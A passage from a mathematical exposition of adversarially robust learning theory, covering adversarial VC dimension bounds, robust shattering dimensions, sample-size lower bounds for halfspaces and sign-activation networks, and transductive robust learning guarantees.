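The dimension can also remain large under the relaxed loss. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) constructs, for every ρ below 1 and every m, a class with VC dimension at most 1 whose relaxed loss class has dimension at least m. The construction adds to each ball a shared region that has probability exactly ρ, the full tolerance, and that every predictor labels -1. In each ball where v_i = 1, a private region of any positive probability then takes h_v over the limit,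 so the losses of h_v again match the bits of v. The shared regions do not raise the VC dimension, because all predictors agree on them.

This construction depends on the sharp cutoff at ρ, where a tiny change in the fraction of errors changes the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues show that the problem disappears with a gradual loss, such as the fraction of mislabelled perturbations divided by ρ and capped at 1. With such a loss, every class of finite VC dimension has uniform convergence, whatever the perturbations are. The proof first applies one fixed perturbation rule to the whole sample, so that the ordinary VC bound holds, and then averages over the rules, which cannot increase the Rademacher complexity. For the capped loss, the sample bound grows roughly like d/(ρ²ε²), so it increases without limit as ρ approaches 0.

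## Bounds for finite perturbation sets and neural networks

The hidden-point and grid constructions keep d at 1 while the AVC grows, but they need more and more perturbations per input to do it. This is unavoidable. If every U(x) has at most k points and d is at least 1, then

AVC(H, U) ≤ d(2 log₂ k + 4),

which is O(d log k) for k ≥ 2, whatever points the perturbation sets contain.

### Counting the points that matter

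Take m labelled pairs. The robust loss of h on the i-th pair depends only on the labels that h gives to the points of U(x_i), so all m losses together depend on the labels of at most km points. Two hypotheses that agree on these points have the same losses. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H can label km points in at most (ekm/d)^d ways, so there are at most that many loss patterns. Shattering requires 2^m of them, and therefore

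2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d.

The lemma needs km ≥ d, but if km < d, then m < d too. Setting t = m/d and taking base-2 logarithms turns the condition into t ≤ log₂(ek) + log₂ t. Since log₂ t is at most t/2 + 0.1, t is at most 2 log₂(ek) + 0.2, which gives the bound above.

With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the condition is m ≤ 10 log₂(271.8m). The right-hand side is 153.4 at m = 153 and 153.5 at m = 154, so the AVC is at most 153. Using the exact sum in the Sauer–Shelah lemma instead of (ekm/d)^d lowers this bound to 150. Increasing k to a million raises the first bound only from 153 to 260.

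By the general sample bounds, RERM then needs on the order of (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic setting.

### How log k replaced k

This bound is simpler than earlier results. A 2018 preprint extended an earlier sample bound for finite H to infinite classes with k perturbations per input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour published the journal version in 2022 as *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*. Montasser and colleagues described the preprint's sample size as growing roughly linearly with k, and pointed out that the sample size for their own improper learner grows only roughly logarithmically.

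The abstract of the journal version still gives a sample size of order

(1/ε²)(kd log^(3/2+α)(kd) + log(1/δ))

for any α > 0. The logarithmic bound appears further inside the paper. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, cite its Lemma 1 for the bound on the robust loss class. They print it as d log k, which cannot be exactly right, because at k = 1 it would be 0 while the AVC is d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* also credits Attias and his co-authors with a sample size of order d log(k)/ε in the realizable setting, up to other logarithms, from a single run of RERM.

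The extra factor of k comes from a natural way of writing the robust loss. If the perturbations of each x are numbered from 1 to k, the robust loss is the maximum of k ordinary losses, one for each number. Each of these k loss classes has VC dimension at most d. General results about such maxima allow a different hypothesis in each of the k positions, which gives up to (em/d)^(dk) patterns, so the condition for shattering becomes 2^m ≤ (em/d)^(dk). Substituting m = kn turns this into 2^n ≤ (ekn/d)^d, the same condition as before with n in place of m. The limit on m is therefore k times as large, about 153,000 points instead of 153 in the example.

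Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, show that this increase does occur when the functions are chosen separately. They prove that the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions, is of order pk log k for maxima of k affine functions in p ≥ 4 dimensions. In the adversarial setting, however, a single hypothesis determines all k functions. They also found a mistake in the proof of a bound on maxima in the 2019 conference version of the earlier work, but the counting argument above does not use that bound.

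### Why the logarithm has to stay

The grid classifiers have d = 1, k = 3^p and an AVC of at least p = log k / log 3. Any upper bound must therefore grow at least as fast as log k, even for d = 1. For p = 10, each box has 59,049 points and the AVC is between 10 and 20. The counting argument also gives an upper limit of 20.

The hidden-point class is slightly closer to the limit. It needs only 2^(m-1) perturbations per input to reach an AVC of m, so its AVC is 1 + log₂ k. For larger d, one can place d copies of this class side by side and let H contain every combination of one predictor per copy. This class has VC dimension d and

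AVC = d(1 + log₂ k)

whenever k is a power of 2. The upper bound is therefore correct up to a constant factor for all d and k. With d = 10 and k = 512, the AVC is 100, so the largest AVC possible for d = 10 and up to 1,000 perturbations lies between 100 and 150.

The 2026 bagging method avoids the logarithm by using an improper learner, so the logarithm comes from the adversarial VC dimension (AVC) and is not inherent to robust learning.

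### From finite sets to balls

A finite k can still be enormous. With whole-number pixel values and r = 8, a 28 by 28 image has up to 17^784 perturbations, so log₂ k is about 3,205. For halfspaces on these images, the counting argument gives an upper bound of about 2.5 million on the AVC. The true value is 785 if we ignore the limits on pixel values, because the theorem for halfspaces also applies to a finite set of shifts.

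If pixels can take any real value, k is infinite. Replacing each ball with a finite grid does not bound the AVC for the ball, because a hypothesis can be right at every grid point and wrong somewhere between them. Ashtiani and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the predictor and relaxing the comparison. The adversary can move inputs by up to r, but the learner's robust risk only has to be within ε of the lowest robust risk in H at the slightly larger radius (1 + γ)r.

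Their learner uses a grid that has a point within γr of every input. It runs RERM against only the grid points within (1 + γ)r of each training input, then gives every input the label that the resulting hypothesis assigns to the nearest grid point. This final predictor is generally not in H. If it errs at some z within r of x, the hypothesis found by RERM errs at the grid point nearest to z, which is within (1 + γ)r of x, so RERM already counted this example as an error. The finite bound applies with log k of order p(log p + log(1 + 1/γ)), so the sample size is roughly dp/ε² times logarithmic factors.

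For the realizable setting, Ashtiani and colleagues also analyse a learner that does not need a grid. It runs RERM at radius (1 + γ)r, then gives each input the majority label in the ball of radius γr around it. If a majority label is wrong, the errors fill a substantial part of the larger ball of radius (1 + γ)r. The proof, but not the learner, uses a finite set of order d(1 + 1/γ)^p points that detects every error region of that size.

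### Networks with sign activations

The halfspace theorem bounds the AVC for infinite perturbation sets using the geometry of a single linear boundary. A neural network combines many such boundaries. In a network with sign activations, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and -1 otherwise. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the last layer is a single neuron that outputs the label. Let W be the total number of weights and thresholds.

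Without an adversary, the VC dimension of such a network is at most 2W log₂(eW). *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes this bound to Baum and Haussler. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches a layer-by-layer proof of a similar bound. Each neuron is a halfspace classifier on the outputs of the previous layer. Once those outputs are fixed on m examples, a neuron with w weights and thresholds can produce at most (em)^w patterns. Multiplying over all neurons gives at most (em)^W patterns for the whole network. Shattering the m examples requires 2^m patterns, so 2^m ≤ (em)^W.

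Qi and Wilder claim that this O(W log W) bound still holds when an adversary perturbs inputs within a norm ball. Their argument follows the ordinary proof. The adversary can change only the input, so Qi and Wilder treat only the first layer as corrupted. Each neuron in that layer is a halfspace with an AVC of p + 1, the same as its VC dimension, so they multiply the same numbers of patterns as in the ordinary proof.

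The multiplication is valid only if the corrupted outputs of the first layer determine what the later layers can do. They do not, as two small networks on the real line show. Let U(0) be the interval from -1 to 1, and let both networks output +1 exactly when their two hidden neurons, A and B, both output +1:

| | A outputs +1 when | B outputs +1 when | Label on U(0) | Robust loss at (0, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
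| First network | z > 0.5 | z < -0.5 | always -1 | 0 |
| Second network | z > -0.5 | z < 0.5 | both labels | 1 |

In both networks, A and B each take both values on U(0), so all four corrupted neurons output ⊥ at 0. The second layers are also identical. But only the first network is robustly correct on (0, -1), because the adversary must choose a single z as the input to both neurons, and in that network no z makes both output +1. The outputs of the corrupted neurons don't determine whether such a z exists.

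Another, smaller gap is that AVC counts losses on labelled pairs, but a hidden neuron has no correct label. Counting the neuron's losses for both labels closes this gap, because the two losses together determine whether its corrupted output is -1, +1 or ⊥. No similar fix recovers the missing information about combinations of neurons.

Qi and Wilder's proof does not establish their conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The layer-by-layer count works if each U(x) has at most k points, because one can apply it directly to the km perturbed inputs, but infinite perturbation sets need a different method. In the finite case, the count gives 2^m ≤ (ekm)^W, so the AVC is at most of order W log(kW).

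### Classes defined by polynomial formulas

Suppose that each hypothesis h_w in the class is specified by a list w of W real parameters, and that h_w(z) = +1 exactly when w and z satisfy one fixed formula, which combines s polynomial inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". Halfspaces are an example, with the single inequality a·z - b > 0. Networks of a fixed size also qualify if they use sign activations or ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0.

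In 1968, Warren bounded the number of sign patterns that a list of polynomials can produce. In a form that also counts zeros, his theorem implies that N polynomials of degree at most D in W variables produce at most (8eDN/W)^W patterns of signs, provided that N ≥ W. For m fixed inputs, the formula involves ms polynomials in w, and their signs determine all the labels. Without an adversary, shattering therefore requires

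2^m ≤ (8eDsm/W)^W.

This is the same condition as for finite perturbation sets, with W in place of d and 8Ds in place of k, so the VC dimension is O(W log(8Ds)).

Now add an adversary, and suppose that a polynomial formula also describes when z belongs to U(x). For the Euclidean ball of radius r, it is (z_1 - x_1)² + ... + (z_p - x_p)² ≤ r². A negative example (x, -1) has robust loss 1 exactly when

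there exists a z such that z is in U(x) and h_w(z) = +1.

For a positive example, -1 replaces +1. The only new part is "there exists a z", an existential quantifier over the p coordinates of z. Tarski proved that every polynomial formula over the real numbers is equivalent to one without quantifiers. Removing the quantifier here gives a longer formula in w and x alone, with finitely many polynomial inequalities. Warren's theorem applies to it as before, so the AVC is finite.

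School algebra contains a familiar case of Tarski's theorem. For a ≠ 0, the statement "there exists a real z with az² + bz + c = 0" is equivalent to b² - 4ac ≥ 0, which does not mention z. For halfspaces and the Euclidean ball, the adversary can reach the positive side from x exactly when

a·x > b or r²(a_1² + ... + a_p²) > (b - a·x)².

These are two inequalities of degree at most 2 in the p + 1 parameters. Substituting s = 2, D = 2 and W = p + 1 into the condition for shattering gives an AVC of at most about 9.7(p + 1). The correct value is p + 1, so the general method's bound is about ten times too large here.

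In return, the method covers much more than halfspaces. The perturbation sets need not be convex, and their shape may vary from one input to another as long as one formula describes them all. The method also explains why the union of the hidden-point classes can have infinite AVC. That union cannot come from a single polynomial formula with a fixed number of parameters, since every class of that kind has finite AVC under balls.

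Quantifier elimination can produce very long formulas. When eliminating p variables, algorithms that Basu, Pollack and Roy developed in the 1990s turn s polynomials of degree D into about s^(p+1) D^(O(p)) polynomials of degree up to D^(O(p)). The bound depends only on the logarithm of these numbers, so the AVC is at most of order Wp log(sD). This is larger than the bound for the ordinary VC dimension by roughly a factor of p.

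Sigmoid and tanh activations contain exponentials, so polynomial formulas do not cover them. *On sample complexity of neural networks* (2019) considers the more general class of networks definable in an *o-minimal* structure, where every definable subset of the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. Adding a quantifier to a definable formula gives another definable formula, and every definable family has finite VC dimension. These networks therefore have finite AVC under any definable perturbation sets, including the usual norm balls. The result covers sigmoid, tanh and ReLU networks, which Qi and Wilder had left to future work because their method could not handle neurons with continuous outputs. However, the argument gives no practical estimate of how large the AVC is.

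Some restriction on the activation function is necessary. *On sample complexity of neural networks* recalls that certain networks with smooth activations have infinite VC dimension even without an adversary. For definable networks, the paper bounds the sample size using the VC density, which describes how fast the number of patterns grows with m. In an o-minimal structure, a family with W parameters produces at most m^W patterns, up to a constant factor and an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The robust loss class has the same W parameters as the network because z is not a parameter. An adversary can therefore greatly increase the constant but cannot raise the VC density above W.

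### An explicit bound for sign networks

For sign networks, we can do the elimination by hand. Let the first layer have n neurons, and let U(x) be the box of inputs that differ from x by at most r in each coordinate. The boundaries of the n neurons cut the input space into cells. The first layer's outputs are constant within each cell, so the label is too. The robust loss at (x, y) is 1 exactly when U(x) meets a cell with the wrong label. We can therefore bound the number of loss patterns by counting the ways the network can label the cells and the ways the cells can meet the m boxes.

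The later layers receive at most 2^n different inputs from the first layer. If they have W₂ weights and thresholds, they can label these inputs in at most (e · 2^n)^(W₂) ways, by the ordinary counting bound.

A cell meets a box when n + 2p linear inequalities have a common solution, one inequality for each neuron and two for each coordinate of the box. Helly's theorem reduces this to groups of p + 1 inequalities, and the signs of determinants formed from their coefficients decide whether each group has a solution. There are fewer than 2^(n+3p+1) such determinants per example, and each is a polynomial of degree at most p + 1 in the first layer's weights and thresholds. Warren's theorem bounds the number of their sign patterns across all m examples. Multiplying the two counts shows that shattering requires

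m ≤ W(n + 3p + 6 + log₂ m),

and hence AVC = O(W(n + p + log W)). This is larger than the O(W log W) that Qi and Wilder claim, but still polynomial in the size of the network. It also avoids the error in their argument, because it keeps track of which combinations of neuron outputs the adversary can reach.

### Networks of realistic size

Consider a small network for images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 128 hidden neurons and one output. It has W = 100,609 weights and thresholds. The bounds are:

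| Quantity | Number of points |
|---|---|
| Lower bound on VC dimension and AVC | 100,352 |
| Upper bound on VC dimension, 2W log₂(eW) | 3.6 million |
| Upper bound on AVC for boxes, from cells | 250 million |
| Upper bound on AVC for 17^784 perturbations, from counting points | 325 million |

The lower bound comes from Baum's 1988 construction. Two neurons with parallel boundaries can enclose a thin slab around a hyperplane through 784 points. The 128 neurons form 64 slabs, which can pick out any 50,176 points from a set in general position, where no hyperplane contains more than 784 points. By picking out the points with the rarer label, the network can produce every labelling of 100,352 such points. No point lies on a boundary, so scaling up the points and thresholds makes each label hold on a whole box of radius r. The AVC is therefore at least 100,352 as well.

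MNIST has 60,000 training images at this resolution. Even if the AVC were known exactly, it could not give a useful guarantee for all distributions from a sample of that size. If D is uniform on the 100,352 shattered pairs, the sample misses at least 40,352 of them, so RERM may return a network with a robust risk of at least 0.40.

For deeper networks, the ordinary VC dimension is already larger. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) reports that for ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, it is at least of order WL log(W/L) and at most of order WL log W. The survey concludes that values this high offer little practical guidance. Qi and Wilder suggest that real networks may be vulnerable because their training sets are much smaller than the sample bound. The bound cannot confirm this, since it is only a number of examples that is enough for the worst distribution.

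According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, VC bounds are informative only when the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of weights. Many deep networks have far more weights than training examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet they generalize on natural data. The count of sign patterns includes every pattern that some choice of weights can produce, even patterns that are unlikely on natural data or that gradient-based training would never reach.

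## Robust shattering and lower bounds on sample size

A large AVC does not prove that a problem is hard, because the robust loss class shatters examples whose labels are fixed, as in the example with U(x) = {0, x}. A lower bound on the sample size requires examples whose labels the learner cannot know in advance. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proposed two ways of counting such examples.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

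The simpler dimension is the whole-region shattering dimension VC_U(H). It is the largest m for which there are inputs x_1, ..., x_m such that, for every choice of labels y_1, ..., y_m, a single h in H gives label y_i to every point of U(x_i) for all i.

In the plane, we can picture m discs of radius r, each coloured solid red or solid blue. VC_U(H) is at least m if H contains a matching predictor for each possible colouring of these discs. The discs cannot overlap, because the shared part would need both colours when one disc is red and the other is blue.

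VC_U gives a lower bound on sample size for the same reason the ordinary VC dimension does. A learner that has seen no example from a disc has no information about that disc's colour.

### Shattering with pairs of perturbation sets

The adversary can cause the same uncertainty with less. The *robust shattering dimension* dim_U(H) is the largest m for which H robustly shatters some points x_1, ..., x_m. This means that there are inputs z_1+, z_1-, ..., z_m+, z_m- with two properties:

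- x_i lies in both U(z_i+) and U(z_i-), for every i;
- for every choice of labels, some h in H gives +1 to all of U(z_i+) wherever y_i = +1, and -1 to all of U(z_i-) wherever y_i = -1.

For a single i, the condition can be pictured as two overlapping discs, the left centred at z_i- and the right at z_i+, with x_i in the overlap. If y_i = +1, the predictor must label the whole right disc positive, but it may label the rest of the left disc in any way. If y_i = -1, it must label the whole left disc negative, and it may label the rest of the right disc in any way. For each of the 2^m combinations of labels y_1, ..., y_m, H must contain a predictor that meets this condition for every i.

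The adversary can turn either clean input, z_i+ or z_i-, into x_i. A classifier that receives x_i cannot determine which of the two was the original input.

### Why every learner needs this many examples

Theorem 10 of the 2019 paper gives lower bounds that hold for all learners, proper or improper. In the realizable setting, a learner needs at least a constant times

(dim_U(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. In the agnostic setting, ε² replaces ε.

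To prove the realizable bound, let n = dim_U(H), fix n robustly shattered points, and choose each label y_i by a fair coin toss. Let z_i denote z_i+ if y_i = +1 and z_i- if y_i = -1. Let D be the distribution that gives probability 1 - 8ε to (z_1, y_1) and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the n - 1 rare examples (z_2, y_2), ..., (z_n, y_n). By robust shattering, some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk on D.

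If the i-th example is missing from the sample, the sample contains no information about y_i. The learner's predictor must give x_i some label, and the adversary can move either of the two possible true inputs to x_i. The predictor therefore makes a robust error on this example with probability at least 1/2.

Now let m = (n - 1)/(32ε). On average, the sample contains 8εm = (n - 1)/4 draws of rare examples. By Markov's inequality, the number of such draws is at most (n - 1)/2 with probability at least 1/2, and then at least half of the rare examples are missing. The expected robust risk in that case is at least

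(n - 1)/2 · 8ε/(n - 1) · 1/2 = 2ε.

Errors on rare examples contribute at most 8ε to the risk, so an average contribution of 2ε means the risk is at least ε with probability at least 1/7. Overall, the learner fails with probability at least 1/14 on average over the coin tosses, so it fails with at least that probability for some fixed choice of labels.

For halfspaces on 28 × 28 pixel images, dim_U is 785, as shown below. With ε = 0.05, the argument proves that 490 examples are too few if the learner must succeed with probability above 13/14. A lower bound of the same size holds for ordinary learning.

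The log(1/δ) term comes from comparing two distributions. Both put probability 1 - ε on (z_1+, +1). The first puts the remaining ε on (z_2+, +1), and the second puts it on (z_2-, -1). If m is at most log(1/δ)/(2ε), then with probability at least δ the sample contains only copies of (z_1+, +1). The learner then has to guess the label of x_2, and its guess is wrong under one of the two distributions. This argument needs two robustly shattered points, although the theorem as printed covers every class. If U(x) is the whole domain, dim_U is at most 1, and a single example is enough in the realizable setting for any ε and δ.

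For the agnostic bound, D includes both members of every pair. A coin toss decides which of the examples (z_i+, +1) and (z_i-, -1) gets probability (1 + α)/(2n), and the other gets (1 - α)/(2n). The adversary can move both inputs to x_i, so every predictor is wrong on at least one of them. The best hypothesis in H is wrong only on the less likely example in each pair and has robust risk (1 - α)/2. A learner that picks the wrong example in a constant fraction of the pairs has excess risk of order α, so α must be of order ε. Finding the more likely example in one pair takes about 1/α² draws from that pair, just as it takes about 1/α² tosses to tell which way a coin is biased. With n pairs, the total is of order n/ε².

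Hanneke and Shaeiri prove upper bounds of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for improper learners under any perturbation map. They call these bounds optimal because setting U(x) = {x} recovers ordinary learning, where matching lower bounds are known. The bounds are therefore the best possible in terms of d alone. For a particular U, Theorem 10 implies that if dim_U(H) is of the same order as d, no learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

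### A class with VC_U = 0 that no learner can learn

A finite VC_U does not guarantee learnability. Proposition 9 of the 2019 paper shows this with pairs of balls that touch at a single point, and the construction works even on the real line.

Let U(x) = [x - 1, x + 1]. The perturbation sets of the inputs 1 and 3 are [0, 2] and [2, 4], which share only the point 2. Place infinitely many such pairs along the line, far apart. Let H be the set of all predictors that give +1 to the left interval of each pair, -1 to the right interval, and +1 everywhere outside the pairs, with either label allowed at each touching point.

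All predictors agree except at isolated points, so no interval of length 2 can be entirely positive under one predictor and entirely negative under another. Hence VC_U(H) = 0. But H robustly shatters the touching points, with the left centre of each pair as z_i+ and the right centre as z_i-. This makes dim_U(H) infinite, and by Theorem 10 no learner can succeed, whatever the size of its sample. (The printed formula for the predictors swaps the labels in one of its two cases. The explanation after it matches the construction described here.)

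Every predictor gives +1 to the left centres and -1 to the right centres, so the learner can label all clean inputs without any data. But it does not know which of the two centres D produces in each pair, so it does not know which label is correct at the touching point. Unlabelled inputs would reveal this just as well as labelled ones.

The same division appears in semi-supervised learning, where the learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. Gourdeau reports that, in a 2022 analysis of the realizable setting, the number of labelled examples needed is linear in VC_U, and the number of unlabelled inputs is linear in the sample size of fully supervised robust learning. In the example with touching intervals, VC_U is 0 and the fully supervised sample size is infinite.

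*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) uses the finiteness of dim_U as a necessary condition in the same way. It constructs a class that robustly shatters an infinite sequence of points and concludes that no learner can achieve a robust risk below 1/2. The 1/2 comes from taking D to be uniform over N of the shattered positions, with N much larger than m. Nearly all of these positions are then missing from the sample, and the learner is wrong at each missing position with probability at least 1/2.

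### How the four dimensions compare

For every H and U,

VC_U(H) ≤ dim_U(H) ≤ min(VC(H), AVC(H, U)).

The first inequality holds because the two discs in a pair can be the same disc. If H gives every combination of constant labels to U(x_1), ..., U(x_m), then any choice of one point from each U(x_i) is robustly shattered, with z_i+ = z_i- = x_i.

The bound by VC(H) holds because each robustly shattered point x_i belongs to both sets in its pair, so the predictor for a given choice of labels gives y_i to x_i itself. H therefore shatters x_1, ..., x_m in the ordinary sense.

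To prove the bound by AVC(H, U), we take the examples (z_1+, +1), ..., (z_m+, +1). For each choice of labels y_1, ..., y_m, we use the corresponding predictor. If y_i = +1, it outputs +1 on all of U(z_i+), so its robust loss on the i-th example is 0. If y_i = -1, it outputs -1 on x_i, which lies in U(z_i+), so its robust loss is 1. All 2^m loss patterns therefore occur, and the robust loss class shatters these examples.

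The table compares the dimensions for the classes met so far:

| Class and perturbation sets | VC_U | dim_U | VC | AVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces in p dimensions, balls of radius r | p + 1 | p + 1 | p + 1 | p + 1 |
| One positive point on Z^p, boxes of radius 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | p to 2p |
| All labelings of n points, b blocks | b | b | n | b |
| n pairs of touching balls | 0 | n | n | n |
| All predictors on the real line, U(x) = {0, x} | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

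If p + 1 affinely independent points are far enough apart, halfspaces can label the balls around them in every possible way. So VC_U = p + 1, and the inequalities then give dim_U = p + 1 as well. The best possible learner therefore needs on the order of p/ε examples to learn halfspaces robustly in the realizable setting and p/ε² in the agnostic setting, ignoring the terms in δ.

On the grid, no predictor is positive on a whole box, so both robust dimensions are 0. The lower bound is then trivial, while the AVC suggests that the sample size must grow with p. The lower bound is accurate here, since a learner can solve this problem without any data.

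In the block example, choosing one input from each block gives VC_U ≥ b, and the AVC is b, so dim_U, which lies between them, is also b. The VC dimension overstates the difficulty here, and it does so even more in the last row. All perturbation sets in that row share the point 0, so no predictor can be robustly correct on two inputs with opposite labels, and dim_U is 1 although both VC and AVC are infinite.

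### Margins and fat-shattering

For halfspaces and Euclidean balls of radius r, VC_U is the largest number of points that halfspaces can shatter with a margin of r. A halfspace gives one label to the whole ball around x only if its boundary is more than r away from x, so labelling m balls in every way is the same as shattering their centres with that margin.

Learning theory measures this kind of shattering with the *fat-shattering dimension* of a class of real-valued functions. The class shatters m points at scale r if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every choice of labels, some function in the class is at least r above the level at the points labelled +1 and at least r below it at the others. Montasser and colleagues note that, for linear predictors and Euclidean balls, VC_U is exactly the fat-shattering dimension at scale r. The reference levels can all be set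 to 0 in this case because, for each choice of labels, half the difference between the function for those labels and the function for the opposite labels is also linear and achieves the same margin around 0.

If the inputs are spread over all of space, the margin costs nothing, because one can always move the points farther apart. It becomes a real restriction when all inputs lie within some distance R of the origin. Suppose that halfspaces can label the balls around m such inputs in every way, where m is even. Choose labels with m/2 of each sign. For some unit vector a and offset b,

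y_i(a·x_i - b) > r for every i.

Adding these inequalities cancels the offset and leaves a·(y_1x_1 + ... + y_mx_m) > mr. The vector y_1x_1 + ... + y_mx_m must therefore be longer than mr. This holds for every balanced choice of labels, so it also holds on average over them. For two different inputs, the average of y_i y_j is -1/(m - 1), and a short calculation shows that the mean squared length of the vector is at most m²R²/(m - 1). This mean has to exceed m²r², and so

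m < R²/r² + 1.

If m is odd, dropping one point shows that the limit is at most one higher. The bound does not depend on p. It is tight for even m if p is large enough, because the vertices of a regular simplex inscribed in the sphere of radius R attain the bound.

For example, if the pixel values of 28 by 28 images lie between 0 and 1, every image is within a Euclidean distance of R = 14 of a uniform grey one. If the adversary can move images by a distance of r = 2, then R²/r² is 49 and VC_U is at most 49. The AVC is still 785. Restricting the inputs to a small region does not lower the AVC, because the robust loss class shatters positive examples that lie arbitrarily close together.

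The smaller number, VC_U, does not give the true sample size, because dim_U stays large. Take a unit vector e and p affinely independent points c_1, ..., c_p, all perpendicular to e and very close to the origin. Let z_i+ = c_i + re and z_i- = c_i - re, so that the balls of radius r around z_i+ and z_i- touch at c_i. The hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to e contains every c_i, and a slight tilt puts each c_i on whichever side its label requires. The tilt also brings the boundary closer to other parts of the balls, but this effect shrinks with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt labels every chosen ball correctly. Halfspaces therefore robustly shatter p points as soon as R is slightly larger than r, even though the margin bound limits VC_U to 3 at that R. In the image example, dim_U is at least 784.

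By Theorem 10, every learner then needs on the order of p/ε examples in the worst case, even for inputs confined to a small ball. This is consistent with the classical theory of margins, in which sample sizes of order R²/r² suffice regardless of p. That theory assumes that some halfspace separates the data with margin r, but it bounds only the ordinary risk of the learned classifier. The inputs c_i + re and c_i - re are easy to classify when unperturbed, but the points c_i, which only an adversary would produce, are hard to label. The construction also requires c_i + re and c_i - re to lie barely more than r from the boundary, so it fails for data with a clearly larger margin.

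Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, make the same point about *partial concept classes*, whose hypotheses may be undefined on some inputs. If ⊥ is read as "undefined", the corrupted hypotheses form such a class, with VC dimension VC_U. But learners for partial classes are only guaranteed to make few errors on inputs drawn from D, and the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations of those inputs.

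### The relaxed dimension and its version of Sauer's lemma

*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) relaxes the definition of dim_U to obtain an upper bound in a different setting. Robust shattering fixes the two discs around each point in advance, while the relaxed definition lets the discs depend on the whole list of labels. Under the relaxed definition, H shatters x_1, ..., x_m if, for every choice of labels y_1, ..., y_m, there are inputs z_1, ..., z_m and a predictor h in H such that each x_i lies in U(z_i) and h assigns y_i to every point of U(z_i). The largest such m is the relaxed robust shattering dimension, rdim_U(H), which lies between dim_U(H) and VC(H).

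The relaxation can greatly increase the dimension. Let H contain one predictor h_y for each string y of m labels, with h_y(x_i) = y_i. For each i and y, add an input z_{i,y} whose perturbation set consists of x_i and one private point. Choose the labels of the private points so that only h_y gives both points in this set the same label. Let the adversary move every other input anywhere, which makes all predictors wrong on it. Then rdim_U(H) = m, because each string of labels has its own perturbation sets. But at most one predictor is constant on any given perturbation set, so dim_U(H) and AVC(H, U) are both 1. In the realizable setting, a single example reveals the right predictor, so a large relaxed dimension does not imply that learning needs many examples.

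Its purpose is to count labelings. For n points x_1, ..., x_n, consider only the labelings that come from some h in H for which each x_i lies in a perturbation set where h is constant. The 2021 paper proves that their number is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, rdim_U(H)).

This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma with the relaxed dimension in place of d. The printed proof repeats the usual induction on n, but the result also follows directly from the original lemma, because the qualifying labelings form a set of strings, and if every pattern of labels occurs at certain positions, the points at those positions meet the relaxed definition. The statement would be false for dim_U. In the example above with m = 10, all 1,024 labelings of the ten points qualify, while a dimension of 1 would allow only 11.

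The lemma applies to *transductive* learning, where the learner gets n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, and only has to label those test inputs. The adversary may have perturbed all 2n inputs. The learner looks for a hypothesis in H that, for each input received, gives the same label to that input and to every clean input the adversary could have perturbed into it. On the training inputs, this label must also be correct. The learner never sees the clean inputs, but such a hypothesis gives each of them the same label as its perturbed version. It is then enough to count labellings of the 2n clean inputs and to split those inputs at random into training and test halves, as in the classical proof.

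With probability at least 1 - δ, the fraction of test inputs that the learner mislabels is at most

(rdim · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

The dimension here is that of the inverse map, which sends each z to the set of inputs that the adversary can turn into z. For balls of a fixed radius, this map equals U. With a relaxed dimension of 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.5%. If U(x) is the whole domain, the relaxed dimension is at most 1 even when d is infinite, so the bound can be far smaller than one based on d.

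The guarantee requires a stronger assumption than usual realizability. Some hypothesis in H must have zero robust risk against an adversary who can replace x with any input whose perturbation set overlaps that of x. If the perturbation sets are balls of radius r, this adversary can move x by up to 2r. Without this assumption, the bound becomes two or three times the lowest robust risk against the stronger adversary, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. The result also does not carry over to learners that must output a predictor, because in the transductive setting the adversary must commit to perturbations of the whole test batch, and the learner sees them all before it answers.

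### Whether a finite dim_U is enough

By Theorem 10, learning requires a finite dim_U. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a finite dim_U is also sufficient. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues conjectured, without proof, that it is not. They expected that dim_U can stay bounded while the number of examples needed grows without limit. Montasser repeats the question in his 2023 thesis.

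A class is learnable if either its VC dimension or its AVC is finite. Any class that confirms the conjecture outright, with a finite dim_U and no successful learner, must therefore have infinite VC dimension and infinite AVC. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* settles another conjecture from the 2022 paper, that an exact measure of robust learnability is at most of order d. That result does not decide the question about dim_U, which concerns classes where d is large or infinite.

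The reason to doubt that dim_U is sufficient is that it asks for a complete cube, with two fixed options at each position and all 2^m combinations available. A learner can face the same uncertainty without one. Take inputs a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4 with labels +1, -1, +1, -1, and arrange them in a ring so that the perturbation sets of neighbours overlap. Do the same with b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4. Let H contain eight predictors, each robustly right on exactly one of these pairs:

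a_1b_1, a_2b_1, a_2b_2, a_3b_2, a_3b_3, a_4b_3, a_4b_4, a_1b_4.

Suppose D produces the two members of one pair and the learner has seen only b_1. The other member is then a_1 or a_2, which have opposite labels and share a perturbation, so the learner has to guess the label of the shared point. The same happens when it has seen only one member of any other pair. Yet dim_U is only 1, because robustly shattering two points would require two a's that both occur with the same two b's, and here any two a's have at most one b in common.

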